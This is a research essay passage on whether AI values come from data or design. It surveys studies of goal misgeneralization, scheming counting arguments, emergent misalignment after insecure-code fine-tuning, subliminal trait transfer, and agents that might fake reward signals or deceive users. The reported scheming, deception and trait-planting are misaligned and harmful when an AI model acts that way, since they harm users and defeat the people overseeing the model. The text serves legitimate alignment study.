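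The evidence that salt appetite is inherited may not apply to many other values. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes recordings from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. Salt pushed their activity below its normal level in ordinary rats, but in rats short of sodium it caused peaks even larger than those the researchers had previously seen with sugar. The researchers know of no other food that can switch between punishment and reward like this. Pope points out that a rat that had to discover the cure for sodium loss by trial and error might die first, so evolution had good reason to provide a shortcut. It is much less clear that evolution provided one for loyalty or honesty.

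### Infants, helpers and hinderers

*The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the best-known evidence that morality is partly inherited, a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Infants aged 6 and 10 months watched a climber try and fail to get up a steep hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it back down. The infants could then reach for one of the two, and 26 of 28 chose the helper.

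*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* reports that infants also chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer. Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that the ability to judge others by how they treat a third party is innate.

That paper also offers a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top, so infants might have liked the helper because it appeared with the bouncing. Hamlin replied with experiments that tested the bouncing against signs of the climber's goal. She found that infants preferred the helper when the climber looked towards the top of the hill, which suggests that they were responding to the climber's goal.

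A more basic problem is that other researchers have struggled to replicate the result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) tested 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, and found that 16 chose the helper.

Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, then ran a much larger test, reported in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024). They analyzed data from 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, from 37 laboratories. Some infants watched the usual scene, and 49% chose the helper. Others watched the characters push an object that showed no signs of life, and 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

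A preference as strong as the one reported in 2007 would have been obvious in a sample of this size. The hill experiment is therefore no longer good evidence for an inborn moral sense.

Infants might still have a weaker preference for helpers, or one that shows up only in other tests. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors* used a scene with a ball rather than a hill, and measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. The 11-month-olds did look more at helpers. The paper suggests that the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill scene, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching.

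Even firm evidence that infants prefer helpers at 11 months would not show whether they inherited or learned the preference, because by then other people have been helping them for almost a year. Failing to find the preference at 6 months would not rule out inheritance either, because some inherited drives appear later. Infants who prefer helpers also may not want to help anyone themselves.

### Inherited rewards and learned desires

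Miller, Byrnes, Pope and Turner agree on more than their exchanges suggest. They all think that people inherit some system of rewards, and that what a person comes to value depends on both those rewards and experience. Some of their examples divide up like this, though the inherited part is a guess in all but the case of salt:

| What the person or animal wants | What the genome may supply | What experience supplies |
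|---|---|---|
| A lever that predicts salt | A rule that salt is good when sodium is low | The link between the lever and salt |
| Ice cream | A reward for sugar | What ice cream is and where to get it |
| A particular friend's company | A reward for seeing smiles | Who the friend is and what makes them smile |
| To get out of debt | Drives such as the one for status | The concept of debt and the state of one's finances |

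Part of the dispute is about words. Byrnes complains that Pope and Turner say "values" where he would say "desires". Nobody has a gene for liking a particular river, but genes may affect a person's taste in scenery, and a good experience there, such as a first kiss, would also make them like it more. Byrnes guesses that describing the inherited reward system would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. A small change to the reward system could still alter a great many learned desires, so its shorter description doesn't make it less important.

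The disagreement is about how many rewards people inherit and how specific those rewards are. Pope and Turner describe the reward circuits as crude, while Byrnes considers them intricate. Miller expects people to have many separate adaptations, such as those for choosing mates, recognising relatives and detecting cheats. He thinks these should be hard for experience to overwrite, because otherwise other people could exploit us by changing what we want. By Margolis and Laurence's definitions, someone who holds Miller's view is a nativist about rewards even if people learn nearly all of their desires.

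To settle this, researchers would have to find the circuits and work out what each one responds to. They have made progress with hunger and salt. Byrnes says they still have to figure out exactly how the circuits work for sympathy, guilt and the other social drives.

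## Whether an AI system's values come from its data or its design

Neuroscientists have to search for the circuits that reward people, but an AI system's designers choose its reward. Even so, AI researchers disagree about where a trained system gets its values.

One view is that an AI system's values come from its training data. After almost a year of training models at OpenAI, James Betker argued in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023) that models approximate their datasets "to an incredible degree". He thought that nearly all models trained on the same dataset, with enough weights and training time, would end up at the same point, whatever their architecture or learning rule. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who helped develop shard theory, are also optimistic that developers can control what a system learns through its training.

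The opposing view is that the data are compatible with many goals, and the learner's biases determine which ones it acquires. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of the chapter's questions, listed in the online supplement *Resources for Chapter 4*, is why an AI trained to be helpful would want the "wrong" things. They answer that there are many ways to perform well in training. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured having descendants but produced people who care about many other things.

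Researchers have tested whether data leave a system's goals open. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply by critics, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. That objection may apply to their larger story about the future, but it does not apply to the question about goals.

### Text that people find and data that they make

Training data comes in two very different kinds. Most pretraining text was written for human readers, with no thought of training a model. Developers also make data to shape a model's behaviour, by paying people to rate its answers, writing principles for another model to judge the answers by, or having one model write examples for another.

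An AI system's values can come from found text, from the learner's own structure, or from data its designers made, such as ratings or principles. Evidence that values follow the data therefore doesn't show how much control the designers have. They may not have intended the values a model learned from found text, but the values it learned from their ratings or principles are partly their work.

### A coin at the end of the level

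Training data can fit more than one goal, and the video game CoinRun is a clear example. The player starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

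The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent's experience did not favor either goal.

An agent that ignores the coin can still bump into it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference came from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

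Changing the data largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. Variation was less effective in a maze game, where an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that corner even after the researchers began placing the cheese elsewhere in a small region around it. The region had to be quite large before the agent stopped relying on location.

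These results partly support both views. The original data left the agent's goal undetermined, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, and a small change to the data was enough to determine it. But the designers had to know which two goals to separate. That was easy in CoinRun, where anyone could see the agent run past the coin, and it could be much harder with a system whose goals show up only in rare situations.

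Something other than the data must have made the agent prefer going right. The researchers saw this more directly in another maze, where they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Following the colour and following the shape fit the training data equally well. The agent chose the gem, which matched the line's colour, in 89% of 102 trials.

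The CoinRun agent also had two parts that learned different things from the same games, an actor that chose moves and a critic that predicted how much reward would follow. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the positions the critic rated highest. The two parts shared most of their network but had different training targets. This is good evidence that the way designers set up learning can affect which goal a system acquires.

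### Counting the possible goals

Some researchers have tried to draw conclusions from how many goals would fit the data. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined such an argument in a 2023 report on scheming, which is when a system behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. It goes roughly like this:

1. A system with almost any ambitious long-term goal could do well in training, if it realised that behaving well would help it reach that goal later.
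2. Far fewer goals would lead a system to behave well for the reasons its developers intended.
3. So unless something about training favours the intended goals, a system that does well is more likely to be a schemer.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The conclusion therefore depends on whether we have such a reason. When applied to an AI's possible goals, a strict version of the argument treats them all as equally likely. Carlsmith put more weight on a hazier version, in which the large number of scheming goals is only a reason to take scheming seriously.

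Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. If the No Free Lunch example had ten yes/no questions instead of three, there would be 1,024 possible inputs. If a network is trained on 900 of them, about 2 × 10³⁷ functions fit the training data, and nearly all of those functions are wrong about roughly half of the other 124 inputs. Yet if the rule is simple, a trained network will often get almost all of those 124 right, because its biases favour simple rules.

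This is a convincing reply to the strict version. CoinRun is further evidence against the strict version, because the agents behaved consistently across training runs with different random seeds. If training picked a goal at random from a vast space, the agents' goals should have varied widely between runs.

The hazier version is harder to dismiss. Networks generalise well partly because researchers spent decades finding architectures and training methods that make them do so, and nobody has a comparable record of preventing scheming. Belrose and Pope's example also doesn't show that the biases favour the goals developers want, and in CoinRun they favoured going right over reaching the coin.

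The reply is also a problem for the view that data determine everything. If biases explain why a network learns one function out of 10³⁷, they must strongly affect what it learns. So we can infer little from the number of possible goals until we know the learner's biases, which researchers have to find by experiment.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether language models pick up values from text about AI. They trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, keeping the architecture the same and changing only the text. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% made-up documents, such as news stories and science fiction, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

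The researchers then described situations to each model and had it choose between two actions. In one situation, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' official goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The made-up documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

| Training text | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
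|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

In the second row, found text about AI, which includes a lot of fiction and many warnings, seems to have made the model's choices worse. In the last row, data made by designers had a much larger effect, despite being only about 1% of the total.

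The effect of the good examples lasted through later training. The researchers gave all the models identical post-training and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs then chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding these documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked almost as well, with 15.2% bad choices after post-training instead of 13.2%.

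Post-training didn't preserve every difference, however. Afterwards, the model that had read about AIs behaving badly chose better than the one that had read ordinary text. The researchers suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, a model doesn't just copy the values in its data.

This is good evidence that data affect what a model says it would do, but weaker evidence about lasting goals. Each question had only two possible answers, and the researchers describe the questions as measuring how the model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. They trained each version only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. They also used a single architecture, so the study didn't test whether another design would have learned the same values from the same text.

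### The same examples with different learning rules

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied a later stage, in which developers train a base model on example conversations. They asked models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and each learned from one of two popular sets of examples.

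About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The models shifted toward the stance most common in their training set. On immigration, training on WildChat made a small Llama model's answers 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral, and most of this change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca hardly changed how often the answers were neutral but made them 15 points more likely to be supportive.

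The people who put these datasets together mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so they probably didn't mean to teach views on immigration. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, a model known for neutral answers and refusals. OpenAI's design choices for GPT-3.5 had already influenced this text, so they may have reached the Llama model through data that somebody else collected.

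Developers usually go on to train a model with pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues found that two popular sets of pairs did little to change the models' values, because the better and worse answers usually expressed similar ones. So they made their own set of 9,453 pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides, and trained the small Llama model on it with three learning rules. When the supportive answer was marked as better, the chance of a supportive answer about immigration changed as follows:

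| Learning rule | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| PPO | 0 |
| SIMPO | +15 |
| DPO | +53 |

Here the starting model and the pairs were the same, but the resulting values still differed. PPO penalizes moving away from the starting model, and the researchers found that weakening this penalty let the values change more. The learning rule seems mainly to have determined how far the model moved, while the data determined the direction. This counts against Betker's claim that learning rules don't matter, though that claim was about models trained long enough to converge, and a penalty like PPO's is meant to prevent convergence.

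### Insecure code and unrelated cruelty

Sometimes a model learns much more than its new data contain. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

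*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models didn't become broadly misaligned when Betley's team fine-tuned them on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. So the flaws in the code can't be the whole explanation. The apparent reason for writing them seems to matter too.

As in CoinRun, the examples fit more than one lesson. Both "write insecure code" and "harm people whenever you can" were consistent with them, and the model leaned towards the broader one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that found the broad behaviour easier for a model to learn than the narrow one. They tried several learning schedules to see whether a model could learn bad financial advice equally well while becoming less harmful in general, and found no clear case where it did.

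The model's state before fine-tuning also mattered. Its internal activity at that stage, measured as it read a question, predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers would be after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data mattered too, since different datasets made the same model misbehave on different questions.

Unlike the bias of a convolutional network, GPT-4o's bias towards the broader behaviour must have come from earlier data, since a network with random weights would not associate security flaws with cruelty. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this idea in a small artificial world, where the pretraining data was easy to vary. For a hard task, misbehaviour spread further after fine-tuning if the pretraining data had included enough of the misaligned behaviour. Developers train language models in stages, so a model's biases at one stage come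 partly from the data used in earlier stages.

### A fondness for owls in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model's starting state can affect whether it picks up a trait from its training data. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy also developed a preference for owls. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, did not appear when the two models were built from different base models.

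As a toy example of how this can happen, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. Its answer about numbers is a + b, and its fondness for owls is b.

- The teacher's designers raise b to 1.5, which also changes its answer about numbers from 2 to 2.5.
- A student starts with both weights at 1 and learns to answer 2.5. Training raises both weights equally, to 1.25, so its fondness for owls rises from 1 to 1.25.
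- In a student with a different origin, the answer about numbers might be a − b + 2. Learning to answer 2.5 raises a to 1.25 and lowers b to 0.75, so this student becomes less fond of owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if the teacher and student start with the same weights, then under suitable conditions a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in real language models. The instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learned a shift in nearly the same direction. Other models represent the same trait differently, so the numbers don't have the same effect on them.

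Recent work has weakened the claim that a shared origin is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They counted a student as successful if it ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every control student. The table shows the share of students that succeeded and the median rise in those students' probability of naming the animal.

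| What teacher and student shared | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97%; 35.3 points | 86%; 9.6 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order (Pythia) or text (OLMo) | 47%; 6.0 points | 37%; 2.1 points |
| Data order (Pythia) or text (OLMo), but not starting weights | 16%; 1.9 points | 48%; 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19%; 0.8 points | 37%; 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore pass between models with different origins, but the effect is much stronger within the same model. Sharing only the starting weights helped a lot in Pythia but not in OLMo. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found no transfer between two larger models from different families. The teacher model had learned to count letters well and wrote answers to unrelated questions. A student from another family trained on those answers scored 9.5% at counting letters, compared with 9.3% for a control.

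Subliminal learning also depends on the method of fine-tuning. Developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead, although Tang and colleagues later produced it in a small model by training all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that limiting how much a student's weights can change made the effect stronger.

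A reader would find nothing about owls in the lists of numbers, so the meaning of the data can't explain the new preference. The preference depends on how the numbers interact with the student's weights and with the method the designers chose. Nobody chose the random starting weights for their effect on this preference, so they don't reflect a design decision about content. Some of a model's values may come from accidents of this kind, though so far the evidence is mostly about minor preferences in fairly small models.

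### Rewards from users and sensors

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton describe agents whose values would depend heavily on the reward. They propose building the reward from measurements of the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For a user who wants to learn Spanish, it might be an exam result. A neural network would choose and combine the measurements, and users would adjust it by saying how satisfied they were.

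This would give designers less direct control over the reward, which would change with each user's feedback. They would still have to decide what the agent can measure, whose feedback counts and how quickly that feedback changes the reward. Silver and Sutton see the flexibility as a safety advantage because, if an agent began to pursue a badly chosen goal, people would show concern and the reward could change before the agent did much harm.

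Steven Byrnes replied in 2025 that the proposal leaves the main problem unsolved. An agent that pursues high readings and satisfied users can get them by helping people, but also by faking the readings or deceiving and pressuring the users. Feedback discourages this only if people notice it and can still correct the agent. A capable agent might therefore behave well only while people can stop it. Byrnes thinks people are kind to one another partly because they inherit social drives, and nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would have the same effect.

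Byrnes's objection is strong against the proposal as written, which describes how rewards could track what users want but barely addresses why an agent would care about the users themselves. It is weaker as a prediction, because nobody has built such an agent. CoinRun adds a separate difficulty, because its agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward couldn't be faked and was exactly what the designers intended. Designers would need both a good reward and experience varied enough for the agent to separate that reward from everything that usually goes with it.

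### The missing experiment

Most of these studies hold the design fixed and change the data, or the reverse. To compare the two, researchers would have to apply Lewontin's norm of reaction to values, training several designs on each of several datasets and measuring the values each combination produces.

Domingues and colleagues have come closest. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, which made 104 combinations, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. They measured each change as a fraction of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

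Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of deceptive answers rose from 20% to 60%, for example, Δ would be the rise of 0.4 divided by the largest possible rise of 0.8, or 0.5. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The same data can therefore have very different effects on different models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the dataset matters. The choice of dataset also made a difference, as some datasets had more than twice the average effect of others.

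But the study can't show that design explains the differences. The researchers used the models as released, so the models differed in pretraining data and post-training as well as architecture. Qwen3.8-27B may have stayed the same partly because the fine-tuning method couldn't modify some of its components. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The researchers trained each combination only once.

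A better test would train 27 models from scratch, one for each combination of three architectures, three collections of text and three random seeds. Tice and colleagues needed 20,000 chip-hours for each of their runs, so this would take 540,000 chip-hours, or about three weeks on 1,000 chips. Large developers could easily run this. If models that read the same text made similar choices whatever their architecture, that would suggest Betker is right about values. If the choices varied more with architecture or seed than with text, the case that values come from the learner's biases would be much stronger. Perhaps the most likely result is that some designs respond to a given text more than others, in which case there would be no general answer to how much data and design each contribute.

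It would be hard to know which architectures to include. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) points out that researchers can't precisely describe how two architectures' biases differ without training both and comparing the results. Three similar transformers might agree only because they share biases.

Researchers could start with CoinRun, which takes little compute. Each of Langosco and colleagues' agents took about 30 hours to train on a single chip that is now old. Testing four architectures, four learning rules, five ways of placing the coin and ten random seeds would take 800 runs and about 24,000 chip-hours. Researchers could then see whether any design makes an agent go for the coin when the training data leave the choice open, and how much the coin's placement must vary before each design does so.
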